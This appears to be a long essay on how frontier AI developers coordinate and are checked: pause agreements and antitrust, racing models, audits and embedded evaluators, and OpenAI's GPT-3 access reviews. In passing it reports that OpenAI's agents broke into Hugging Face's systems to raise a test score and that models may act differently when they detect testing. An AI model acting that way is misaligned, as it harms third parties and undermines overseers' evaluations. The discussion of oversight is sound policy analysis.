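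In June 2026, Jack Clark, by then at Anthropic, an AI company he had co-founded, and his colleague Marina Favaro proposed that leading developers should have a way to slow down together. Each would be able to verify that its rivals had slowed, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) quotes the 2019 paper to explain why a company would not want to pause alone, then shows why a joint pause is legally risky. A court could treat it as an agreement to limit output, which is illegal whatever the reason for it. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement to punish, but each has little reason to expect the others to follow. Companies could also sign separate contracts with a shared auditor, who would order pauses after failed safety tests. This arrangement is easier to defend legally, but one company's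 failure could still stop another's work.

Felstead also points out that the commitments, notices to rivals, inspections and penalties that would make a pause effective would also help to prove that the companies had made an illegal agreement. In the 2019 game, this means that measures that raise trust also make cooperating less attractive. In an earlier Lawfare article, he had argued for safe harbours, rules that would protect specified kinds of safety cooperation from antitrust claims. A law requiring developers to stop at certain danger thresholds would be a cleaner solution, since obeying the law is not a conspiracy, but he thought such a law was unlikely to come soon.

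In September, Anthropic's chief executive called for the industry to limit its speed. Amodei (2026) acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that some forms of coordination would need government support for legal reasons. Two days later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would not wait for an antitrust exemption, and the next day OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, accusing them of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies almost entirely on such public statements. It does not allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake.

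### Collusion against the public

A legal exemption would not address the concern behind the law. The 2019 paper uses a price war as an example of a collective action problem that companies should not be allowed to solve, because customers get lower prices. Askell and colleagues defended cooperation only where competition makes AI less safe than both society and the companies would want. But companies that want to protect their profits can describe any agreement in those terms, and the paper has no procedure for distinguishing such agreements from ones that improve safety. The 2020 appendix does warn that cooperation must not be used to disguise harm to consumers.

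*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the AI companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. The Trump administration called it "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

The suspicion is more serious for an agreement on speed than for one on testing. If every developer has to pass the same safety tests, a newcomer can still win customers with a better product, although expensive tests would favour large companies. If the leading developers agree to improve their products more slowly, they can keep selling the existing ones with less fear of being overtaken. Askell and colleagues had said that developers could cooperate on safety and still compete in research. That is harder to say of the 2026 proposals, since their purpose is to slow research down. The 2019 paper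 already counted a willingness to delay releases as part of responsible development.

Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight at the end of September. Basu (2026) summed up its terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is close to the scrutiny the 2019 paper recommended and avoids the legal trouble of a joint slowdown.

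### More than two developers

With several rivals, one careless company may be enough to make cooperation fail. Suppose the illustrative payoffs stay the same, a developer benefits from mutual care only if every rival takes care, and the rivals decide independently. The chance that all of them take care must still exceed two thirds for care to be worthwhile. With two rivals, each must then be at least 82% likely to take care, and with five rivals, 92%. In 2019, two students released a model of GPT-2's size while OpenAI was still withholding its own.

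The number of companies matters less if they watch one another and respond, but some may be beyond the reach of any agreement. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei estimates that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. He wants an international agreement because an American one could not provide that much time before Chinese developers caught up. Someone who thinks a year or two would be enough, as Amodei suggested in September, can expect much more from a domestic agreement.

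### Whether developers really face these payoffs

Askell and colleagues did not believe that companies are interested only in profit, but assumed it in order to study a bad case. They warned that treating companies this way can make the assumption come true.

Restraint may even be profitable if carelessness endangers everyone's business. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, modelled two companies that can speed up or slow down at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Once the more capable company gets ahead of the safety research, both risk a disaster that would end their profits permanently. At low risk, racing is the only stable outcome. At intermediate risk, both racing and pacing are stable, so expectations matter, as in the two-developer game. At high risk, only pacing is stable.

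Their model also shows how much danger this takes. If two equally capable companies start level with safety research, pacing is worth at least as much to them as racing when

λ ≥ (1 − g) × (α − β)

Here λ is the effective rate of disaster if both race, g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the companies' top speed, and α − β is how fast their profits grow when both race. Suppose profits grow by 20% a year in a race and safety research moves at half the top speed. Pacing then lowers each company's profit growth by about 10 percentage points a year, so racing is more profitable unless the disaster rate reaches about 10% a year. The public would surely want developers to slow down at a much lower rate. Fudenberg and Koh note that companies would pace more readily if they also counted the losses to everyone else.

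Even a large amount of spam from GPT-2 would not have put any AI laboratory out of business, so concern for their own survival gave OpenAI's rivals no reason to delay releases in 2019. Those that did delay mostly cited courtesy or their reputations.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a bleaker model, in which companies fear a rival getting there first more than they fear disaster. Because a disaster would hit both sides, it cancels out when a company compares moving first with moving second. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, a leader that pauses lets safety research catch up, which lowers the risk for both. The results differ largely because one company's restraint makes a disaster less likely in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but only changes who causes it in the other. Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain when companies can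 hide their latest systems for a time, since a company that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a simplified race in which a company advances by 1 in each round if it develops safely and by 1.5 if it does not. The race lasts nine rounds on average. Unsafe development always brings a larger gain in the current round, but each unsafe choice raises the chance that the company will lose everything at the end. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that human players in such a race responded to their opponent's earlier choices and chose unsafe development more often when they were behind.

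This supports the paper's claim that care depends on what rivals do, though the players were not running companies. It also suggests that the company in second place may be the hardest to restrain. Language models that played the game used more extreme and less varied strategies than people did, so they are a poor substitute for human players.

The record of real companies is harder to interpret. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on dangers from advanced technology, asked all laboratories to pause the training of large models for six months, and none did. Felstead thinks this was because none could be confident the others would follow. Amodei's explanation is that the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from studying them during a pause. A promise that rivals would also stop would have solved the lack of trust Felstead describes, but on Amodei's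 account a pause would have had little benefit even if every laboratory had joined.

By 2026 more people in the industry saw a benefit in slowing down. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown, Fortune (2026) reported. That summer OpenAI's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems while trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its training, and that developers might have to slow down to give society time to prepare, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In the paper's terms, the breach seems to have raised his estimate of the shared downside.

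In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that competition can also reward companies for being careful. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then take more interest in those practices. This would reduce the disadvantage of being careful when competitors are not, but the evidence is his account of his own company. He also concedes that commercial pressure towards carelessness is real, and that a careful company in the lead speeds up the whole field.

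In the same essay he announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment, meaning how reliably the model behaves as intended. Anthropic did this without a promise from its rivals, which a company in a strict prisoner's dilemma would not do if it cared only about profit. But six weeks is short, even in a race whose leaders are a few months apart. A better test would be whether Anthropic's rivals delay their own training in response or use the time to catch up.

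## Making developers' claims checkable: the 2020 report

If a company promises to pause training or test a model carefully, its rivals need a way to check whether it is keeping the promise, because their own willingness to take care depends on it. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, which OpenAI's policy team and outside researchers published in April 2020, proposes ways to check such promises. Brundage led the report, which has 59 authors from about 30 organisations. It grew out of a workshop in April 2019, when OpenAI had released only the smallest version of GPT-2.

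### Why principles are not enough

By 2020 more than 80 organisations working on AI, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had published ethical principles. Nobody could enforce these principles, and it was often unclear what they required in a particular case. Outsiders also rarely had enough information to tell whether a company was following its own principles, so critics accused companies of "ethics washing". Brundage and his co-authors compared this with air travel, where passengers rely on a system of laws, technology and professional norms rather than on a manufacturer's advertised concern for safety. Recent crashes had shown that this system was imperfect too.

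The report urged developers to make verifiable claims, which it defined as falsifiable statements whose likelihood people can assess with evidence and arguments. "User data is kept private" is hard to verify because customers and engineers may understand privacy differently, and evidence that satisfies one group may be irrelevant to the other. A much better claim is "Each user's messages stay on their own phone, and only updates to the model leave it", since an engineer with access to the software could check it. But even a true claim of this kind can mislead, because a model may memorise parts of the messages during training and later reveal them.

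### Audits and red teams

In a third-party audit, an outside organisation examines a company's conduct against principles, rules or norms. The auditor can see information that the company has good reason not to publish, such as personal data or trade secrets, and report whether the company's claims are accurate. For example, an auditor could check how a developer tested a model or where it got its data. The public still has to trust the auditor, and the auditor can assess only what the company shows it.

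The authors described four possible arrangements:

- an independent body with government backing to investigate and punish
- an audit within government, involving several agencies
- an audit by one or more private expert organisations
- an internal audit, after which the company publishes some of the results

The last gives outsiders the least assurance, because the company chooses what to examine and what to publish. In 2020 there were no established methods for auditing AI, and it was unclear who would pay for audits. One idea was a "regulatory market", in which a government sets a goal, such as a certain level of safety, and private bodies compete to design and carry out the oversight. The authors recommended only a task force to study how to conduct and fund audits. They thought private audits should supplement government regulation, not replace it.

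A red team searches for flaws by thinking and acting like an attacker. If a company publishes its red team's findings, outsiders learn about particular weaknesses and can ask whether the company has fixed them, but they cannot conclude that there are no others. If the team reports only to the company, outsiders learn little beyond the fact that the team exists.

The report therefore suggested a community of red-team specialists from different organisations. Its members could spot attacks that work against several companies' systems, and smaller developers could share the cost. But companies would have to decide what confidential information to share with people from rival firms, and specialists who used the same methods might all miss the same flaws.

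### Incident reports and computing power

An AI incident occurs when a system behaves in an undesired or unexpected way that causes or could have caused harm. A company that reports one lets everyone else learn from it but suffers the embarrassment alone. To reduce that embarrassment, "Toward Trustworthy AI Development" proposed that a neutral organisation collect reports under non-disclosure agreements and remove the companies' names. The Partnership on AI had already started an incident database, but the people compiling it relied on public information.

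A shared record of incidents would let an outsider ask a developer whether it had guarded against a failure that happened elsewhere. It would not show whether the developer had reported all its own failures, since a company with no entries may have had no incidents or may have kept them secret. The report acknowledged that other mechanisms would be needed to prove the record complete.

Computing power is easier to count. Suppose a company owns 10,000 AI chips and runs them for 90 days, which makes 900,000 chip-days. If it tells an auditor that its only large project used 500,000, the auditor can ask what the other 400,000 were for. The report suggests this kind of comparison as a way to uncover unreported work. It could also help rivals check a promise to pause training, if the auditor could tell training apart from the computing used to serve customers. The comparison would not show whether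 the resulting model was safe.

In 2020 developers had no standard way to measure their use of computing. A simple count of operations is misleading because an operation on 64-bit numbers needs much more hardware than one on less precise 8-bit numbers. Developers also build on models that they or others have already trained, which makes it hard to say how much computing one project used. The report asked at least one laboratory to account for a single project's computing in great detail and say whether others could do the same.

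### The other six mechanisms

| Mechanism | What an outsider could check | What remains unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Bounties: payments to outsiders who report bias or safety problems | Whether specific flaws exist | Flaws that nobody finds, especially if few people look |
| Audit trails: logs of how a company built and ran a system | What happened before an accident | Anything the company did not log |
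| Interpretability: research into how a model reaches its answers | Whether a model decides for acceptable reasons | Whether the explanation matches what the model really does |
| Privacy-preserving machine learning | Limits on who sees personal data and what a model reveals about it | Risks that the chosen technique does not cover, such as theft of the model |
| Secure hardware: protected areas of a chip | Whether data stayed isolated from the rest of the computer | Faults in the chip's design, which researchers have sometimes found |
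| Computing power for universities | Results that otherwise only companies could afford to test | Work that companies keep secret |

One of the privacy techniques, differential privacy, adds random noise to data so that general patterns remain visible while individuals are hard to identify. The authors illustrated the idea with a survey in which people toss coins. Suppose the question is whether someone has ever cheated on their taxes. A person who tosses heads answers honestly. A person who tosses tails tosses again, and says yes for heads and no for tails. If the true share of cheats is t, the share who say yes will be about

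y = t/2 + 1/4

If 40% say yes, then about 30% have cheated, but nobody can tell whether a particular person's yes was honest. An expert can calculate how much protection the noise gives. The noise limits what others can learn from someone's record being in the data, but they may still learn something about that person from the general pattern.

The problem with secure hardware was more practical, since its protected areas, called secure enclaves, existed on ordinary processors but not on the specialised chips that developers used for their largest models. Even on an ordinary processor, a network trained in an enclave in one demonstration took about 5% longer to train and reached 90.8% accuracy instead of 92.4%.

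### Whether anyone could have verified the claim about GPT-2

In *Jack Clark — Building Trustworthy AI Systems*, a Weights & Biases podcast interview from the time of the 2020 report, Clark said that misuses of GPT-2 had been "relatively small". OpenAI had written in November 2019 that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Clark's statement needs different evidence from OpenAI's because it covers what everyone with a copy of the model had done, not just what OpenAI's staff had seen.

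An auditor could have checked the November statement if OpenAI had disclosed which websites its staff monitored, how often they looked, what they counted as misuse and what they found. The auditor could then have repeated some of the searches and asked OpenAI's outside contacts whether they had reported anything that OpenAI left out. It would have been easier to check a narrower claim, such as "we searched these 20 forums every week and found nobody sharing code that uses GPT-2 for spam".

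None of the ten mechanisms could have verified Clark's broader statement. Audit trails would not have covered downloaded copies. A red team could have shown what misuse was possible, but not how much occurred. An incident database could have disproved the statement by recording many cases of misuse, but a lack of entries would have been only weak evidence for it.

The bounties proposed in the report were for flaws in AI systems. A bounty for documented cases of misuse would probably have been the most useful addition, because it would have given people a reason to look for them. If OpenAI had offered a large reward for a year and nobody had claimed it, that would have been fair evidence against widespread misuse by amateurs, though not against misuse by intelligence agencies.

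### From testing models to admitting evaluators

Since GPT-4, OpenAI has given outside testers early versions of its models before release. The evaluation group Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing the final version shortly before release misses some of the most serious risks. A model can do harm while only the company's own staff are using it. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo pointed out that the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in arose in development long before such tests take place.

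METR, a nonprofit founded by Elizabeth Barnes, who co-wrote the 2020 report while at OpenAI, had already begun to examine companies as well as models. For its review of a 2025 Anthropic risk report, METR received internal documents and written answers and interviewed key employees. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. A METR staff member also spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

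In September 2026 Amodei promised to give outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's, and Altman soon made a similar promise for OpenAI. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started with a team from METR. The company said it wanted to be accountable to the public but could not publish everything relevant to safety, the same reason the 2020 report had given for audits.

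A Ukrainian news report, Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, quotes the terms of METR's access to Anthropic. Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove information in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, confidential legal advice and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

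### What METR could and could not publish

Anthropic wrote in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than double. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR, which also read the private version, calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one set of private figures. The public statement was not false, but few readers would have guessed that the number was so close to two.

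This shows what an audit can add, because only someone with both versions could have noticed the difference. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Reviews can also lead to corrections. METR (2026) published two versions of its review of Anthropic's February report because it expected Anthropic to revise the public text.

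METR also made its own estimate of how fast Anthropic was progressing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on the estimate for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on computing power, the kind of evidence the 2020 report had wanted developers to measure better. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

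Anthropic then removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative for their conclusions about risk. The company said the redacted information could speed up other developers, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing but have to trust METR for much of the conclusion.

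### OpenAI's narrower pilots

On 16 November, OpenAI named four organisations that would assess its work in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give details of the organisations' tasks and terms, as do the announcements quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

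| Evaluator | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the controls on them | Six people for four months. Apollo can publish what employees said only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, or training by reward | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
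| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December. OpenAI approves the staff |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish findings |

Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees. She thought evaluators needed those conversations to find out what they were missing. None of the groups could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for this kind of assessment and that it expected to deepen the relationships. It also said evaluators could ask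 to speak to more employees.

Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although Apollo considers internal use a likely source of severe danger. But Transluce's full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so some people outside the company's management will see the unpublished results.

### Whether a permitted check can be independent

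The main objection to all these arrangements is that the developer decides who may check it. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argued that METR was not, because it had too few staff and Anthropic could withdraw its access at any time. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it worked in a shared research centre alongside some of them. Gyges noted that an accountant would normally have to withdraw from auditing people they had lived with or dated. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank cannot remove its examiners.

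Direct payment is only one way an evaluator can come to depend on a company. METR took no money from Anthropic for its November assessment, though it received free use of the company's models, and Transluce is accepting no payment from OpenAI. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. But an evaluator that needs the company's laptops, tools and permission does depend on it operationally, and may hesitate to publish something that could end the arrangement.

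Other evaluators have closer commercial ties. Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. It acknowledged that there was no settled way to fund independent work of this kind. Mowshowitz cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. He thought Goodfire's assessment looked much like contract work.

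METR's conduct so far is some evidence against the objection. It publicly questioned whether Anthropic had crossed a safety threshold and disclosed how much evidence the company had removed, which an evaluator anxious to please would probably have avoided. But METR also agreed that the immediate risk was low, and a finding that could delay a valuable product would be a harder test for both METR and Anthropic.

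Irene Solaiman, who led OpenAI's final report on GPT-2 and is now head of policy at Hugging Face, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Repeatable tests would reduce the need to trust any one evaluator, because others could rerun them. Hugging Face is discussing an evaluation role with Anthropic, so it has an interest in the subject.

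Brundage, who left OpenAI in 2024, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of leading AI developers. He and his co-authors there have proposed four levels of assurance. The lowest is a short audit that relies largely on what the company supplies, and the highest is continuous checking that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. OpenAI's pilots are much closer to the lowest level.

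Illinois has gone beyond voluntary access with a law, signed in July 2026, that will require large developers of the most advanced models to undergo independent audits every year from 2028. It is the first such requirement in any American state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Under the law, a developer can't end all audits because it dislikes a finding, but an auditor may still be reluctant to offend a company that chooses and pays it. According to the 2020 report, reputation helps to keep financial auditors honest, since companies prefer to hire credible ones. The same pressure will work on AI developers only if customers, investors or regulators distrust a company more for hiring a weak auditor.

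## GPT-3, the review of each use, and what became of the team

In June 2020, two months after the report on verifiable claims, OpenAI began to offer its next language model, GPT-3, through an API, which let outsiders send requests to the model while it stayed on OpenAI's computers. The largest version had 175 billion parameters, over 100 times as many as GPT-2, and OpenAI did not release the weights. With GPT-2, the company could mainly choose when to publish each size of the model. It could now choose who used GPT-3 and for what, and could change those decisions later.

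### From publishing weights to selling access

This arrangement suited GPT-3 better than it would have suited GPT-2. Adapting GPT-2 to a particular task usually meant fine-tuning it, which in 2019 required a copy of the weights. GPT-3 could often do a task from a short description and an example or two, so users had less need for their own copy. Few could have run one anyway. Connor Leahy, who had tried to replicate GPT-2 in 2019, estimated that the hardware needed just to run GPT-3 cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

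"Cameron", the senior OpenAI employee whom Shevlane interviewed, said the API began around January 2020 as a research tool. Staff had noticed that they learned more about a model when more of their colleagues tried it. Some soon thought the API might be good enough to sell. OpenAI also had what Cameron called "a slight incentive to try and make some money", because Microsoft had invested in the company.

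At the launch, OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for selling access rather than publishing the model. The revenue would help pay for research, safety and policy work. Small businesses could not have run such a large model themselves. OpenAI could also respond to misuse, whereas it could not change access to a published model that turned out to be harmful. Because all three reasons favoured selling access, we cannot tell from that choice how much safety counted. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) began by noting that OpenAI had once withheld its text generator for fear of misuse and now wanted to sell the technology to companies.

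OpenAI also sought less publicity for GPT-3 than for GPT-2. It held the GPT-3 paper back for some months and released it in May 2020 without a blog post. Cameron told Shevlane that the staff had aimed for "a really big, dull paper", because they worried about drawing attention to progress towards artificial general intelligence. The model became famous anyway in July, when early users of the API showed on Twitter that it could write working software.

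Withholding the weights would have achieved little if someone else had soon published an equivalent, as happened with GPT-2. Cameron had expected OpenAI's lead to last a year at best, but GPT-3 was much harder to copy. Leahy, who helped to lead a volunteer group called EleutherAI that tried to copy it, found that the work took a team of engineers and far more chips than Google would lend. In February 2022, about two years after OpenAI trained GPT-3, the group released a model with 20 billion parameters, roughly a ninth of GPT-3's size.

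### Getting an application approved

At first, anyone who wanted to use GPT-3 had to join a waiting list. OpenAI had received tens of thousands of applications by late September 2020, when it also licensed the model to Microsoft for Microsoft's own products (OpenAI, 2020). People it admitted could experiment with the model up to a quota. Developers then had to pass a second check, the use-case review, before launching a product built on the model.

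On OpenAI's request form, developers had to state what the product did, who would use it, and how much text a user could enter and get back. They also had to describe their safeguards and supply a short video of each feature, including its response to at least one irrelevant or inappropriate input. Since developers chose that input, the video was weak evidence of how the product would cope with someone determined to misuse it. OpenAI's staff sometimes obtained a login and tried the product. OpenAI usually replied to requests within two working days with an approval, a request for more information or a refusal.

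The reviewers gave particular weight to how open-ended an application was. If a product sent GPT-3 any prompt its users typed, those users would have access to the model without first satisfying OpenAI about their intentions. A developer could reduce this risk by restricting the subject or length of the text, checking who the users were, filtering the output or having a person approve it.

OpenAI's rules also depended on the type of use. They excluded products that posted to social media or news sites, targeted advertising, classified people by demographic traits, or dealt with people in sensitive settings such as psychiatry and credit checks. They also banned political and adult applications. The change history at the end of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) begins in February 2021 with a clarification that generators of tweets and Instagram posts were not allowed. OpenAI added detailed requirements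 for borderline cases two weeks later.

Packt's *Exploring GPT-3*, a handbook for developers, applies the guidelines to a sample product that answers questions only from a file its developer has supplied. This narrow scope puts the product in a class the guidelines called "Almost-always approvable". The handbook warns that approval was still not guaranteed, because OpenAI decided each case separately.

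Developers were unsure how OpenAI would decide harder cases. In the OpenAI forum thread *Successful Pre-launch Review Request examples?*, a developer called jkane asked whether anyone had published a successful request, and whether safety mattered more than originality. An OpenAI employee confirmed that safety was the main purpose, and said the reviewers tried to explain refusals so developers could amend their products. Another developer wanted to see refused requests as well. A third had noticed that users might get around the limits on summarising text by uploading a document and asking the question-answering service to summarise it. Publishing a set of decisions, with confidential details removed, would have helped developers and let outsiders judge whether OpenAI treated similar products alike.

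Quotas limited how much text each customer could generate. The price alone would not have deterred a spammer, because a million tokens from the largest model cost about $60. That would buy 20,000 fake comments at 50 tokens each, excluding the cost of the prompts. Quotas also made it harder to steal the model by training another model on large amounts of its output.

### Watching what people did

By March 2021 more than 300 applications were using GPT-3, and it was producing an average of 4.5 billion words a day, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021). Reading all of it would have taken about 37,500 people, each reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day. OpenAI relied on programs to check the text instead. One filter classified text as safe, sensitive or unsafe. The company set it to be cautious, accepting that it would flag more harmless text. Staff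 also built a program to recognise political writing, in case someone used GPT-3 for election propaganda.

OpenAI could correct problems it had not foreseen, as it did with AI Dungeon, an online adventure game in which GPT-3 continued the player's story. In April 2021 it emerged that some players were using the game to produce sexual stories about children. OpenAI's monitoring detected this, and the company asked the game's makers to add a filter. After they added it, players complained about their privacy and about mistakes, such as blocking a mention of an "8-year-old laptop". "Robin", of OpenAI's policy team, told Shevlane that the company had been well prepared for political content but was somewhat surprised by the sexual stories.

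Monitoring worked less well when the text looked innocent. In the summer of 2020, Liam Porr, an undergraduate at Berkeley, published about one self-help article a day for two weeks, nearly all of it written by GPT-3. One reached the top of Hacker News, a popular technology forum. Porr had no access to the model, so a doctoral student ran his prompts for him. Porr stopped when he had made his point, before OpenAI intervened. He told Shevlane that nothing in the articles showed that anyone was misusing the model. The deception was in posting them without saying that a machine had written them, and OpenAI could not see that.

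Jason Rohrer, an independent game developer, also started with a borrowed credential. In 2020 he built Project December, a website where people could talk to ready-made chatbots or design their own. One man used it to create a chatbot that imitated his dead fiancée. Futurism reported that when OpenAI learned of the project, it told Rohrer to dilute it to prevent misuse or shut it down. According to NDTV, he would not accept a monitoring tool. On 1 September 2021 he posted a screenshot of the email that ended the service. He described OpenAI's staff as "unimaginative, uncurious people". A commentator in The Next Web (2021) took OpenAI's side and called the project snake oil.

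The decision was consistent with OpenAI's rules, since a site where users can design any character they like is about as open-ended as a product can be. But it also shows that reviewing each use is less precise when a product is so open-ended. The feature that let a grieving man hold these conversations would also have let someone else build an abusive or manipulative chatbot, so OpenAI could not easily allow one and forbid the other. It could only demand safeguards for everybody, which Rohrer thought would spoil what he had made.

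### The policy team's share of the work

The policy team helped write the rules and study the risks, while other staff ran the reviews and the business. Developers sent their questions to a group that OpenAI called its safety specialists. Greg Brockman, Mira Murati and Peter Welinder, none of whom belonged to the policy team, wrote the launch announcement. Robin described a regular meeting where people from policy, safety and other parts of the company discussed problems with the API, such as whether to test a particular product.

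Miles Brundage, then head of policy research, gave the clearest description in August 2022. In SuperDataScience's podcast interview *A.I. Policy at OpenAI* (2022), he compared his team to an internal think tank. It investigated how people might misuse the models and what biases the models had, and its findings informed the company's product rules. A separate public policy team talked to governments. The division was probably looser in 2020, because both Cameron and Robin spoke of taking part in the monitoring.

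This gave the team steadier influence than it had in 2019. It no longer had to persuade the whole company to withhold a model, because the company already had a commercial reason to keep the weights private and a procedure for turning customers away. But the team now advised on a product that other people managed and that had to earn money. Nobody in these accounts says the policy staff could stop a launch on their own authority.

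### What OpenAI had learned by March 2022

Brundage and seven colleagues, including some from outside policy, published the main account of what they had learned from the API, OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022). OpenAI had detected and stopped hundreds of people or groups trying to misuse GPT-3. Their aims were far more varied than the influence operations it had worried about most, and included promoting dubious medical products and acting out racist fantasies. OpenAI had named spam and abusive posts among its fears in February 2019, so it was surprised mainly by how common such uses were compared with political disinformation.

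OpenAI had also limited the length of GPT-3's output, because earlier influence operations had relied on long misleading articles written by hand. When it relaxed the limits for a few customers, it found that the limits had made little difference to how often people broke the rules. OpenAI came to think that short texts promoting misleading content might be the greater danger. Eric Zelikman had raised a similar concern in 2019 about the use of GPT-2 to write short fake comments.

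Brundage and his colleagues admitted that OpenAI had not removed toxic material from GPT-3's training data as thoroughly as it might have, because it had at first seen the model as an internal research project. They also admitted that OpenAI was slow to respond to some kinds of misuse that it had no clear policy for. Existing tests of language models often missed the problems OpenAI saw in practice, and its own attempts to measure the API's effects on society "often raised more questions than answers".

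The most encouraging finding for OpenAI was that safety could be commercially valuable. Developers strongly preferred InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned to follow instructions, which was also less likely to produce harmful or false text. OpenAI had developed it for safety research, not for customers. But the account also gives a counterexample, fully automated copywriting, which may suit the customer while filling the internet with poor text. More powerful models might also take longer to check, which would delay the profits from them.

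This was much better evidence than OpenAI had about GPT-2, but it is still hard to interpret because OpenAI did not say how many customers it had checked or estimate how many offenders it had missed. The claim of "hundreds" was not yet verifiable by the standard of the 2020 report. OpenAI said it was exploring ways to share statistics on safety incidents that year, which would have helped.

### Why the waiting list and the review ended

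On 18 November 2021, OpenAI opened GPT-3 to anyone in a supported country (OpenAI, 2021). It said progress on safeguards had made this possible, citing its instruction-following models, a free content filter for developers, and its ability to review products and monitor for misuse. It continued to review each product before launch. It banned some material outright, such as adult content, because its systems could not yet reliably tell acceptable examples from harmful ones.

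The review itself lasted less than another year.

| Date | Change | What still needed OpenAI's approval |
|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Private beta begins | Each user and each product |
| November 2021 | Waiting list ends | Each product |
| 25 October 2022 | Developers may launch without waiting for a reply | Nothing in advance, but they still submit the product |
| 9 November 2022 | Developers no longer register products | Nothing in advance |
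| 20 November 2026 | New usage policies take effect | National security and law enforcement uses, and services that pass on direct access to the models |

OpenAI replaced the review with automated and manual monitoring. A developer's forum post, *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*, quotes the company's explanation that this would prevent misuse more effectively and reduce "up-front friction for developers". OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* lists the end of the review among improvements the company made after listening to customers, and credits better monitoring for the change.

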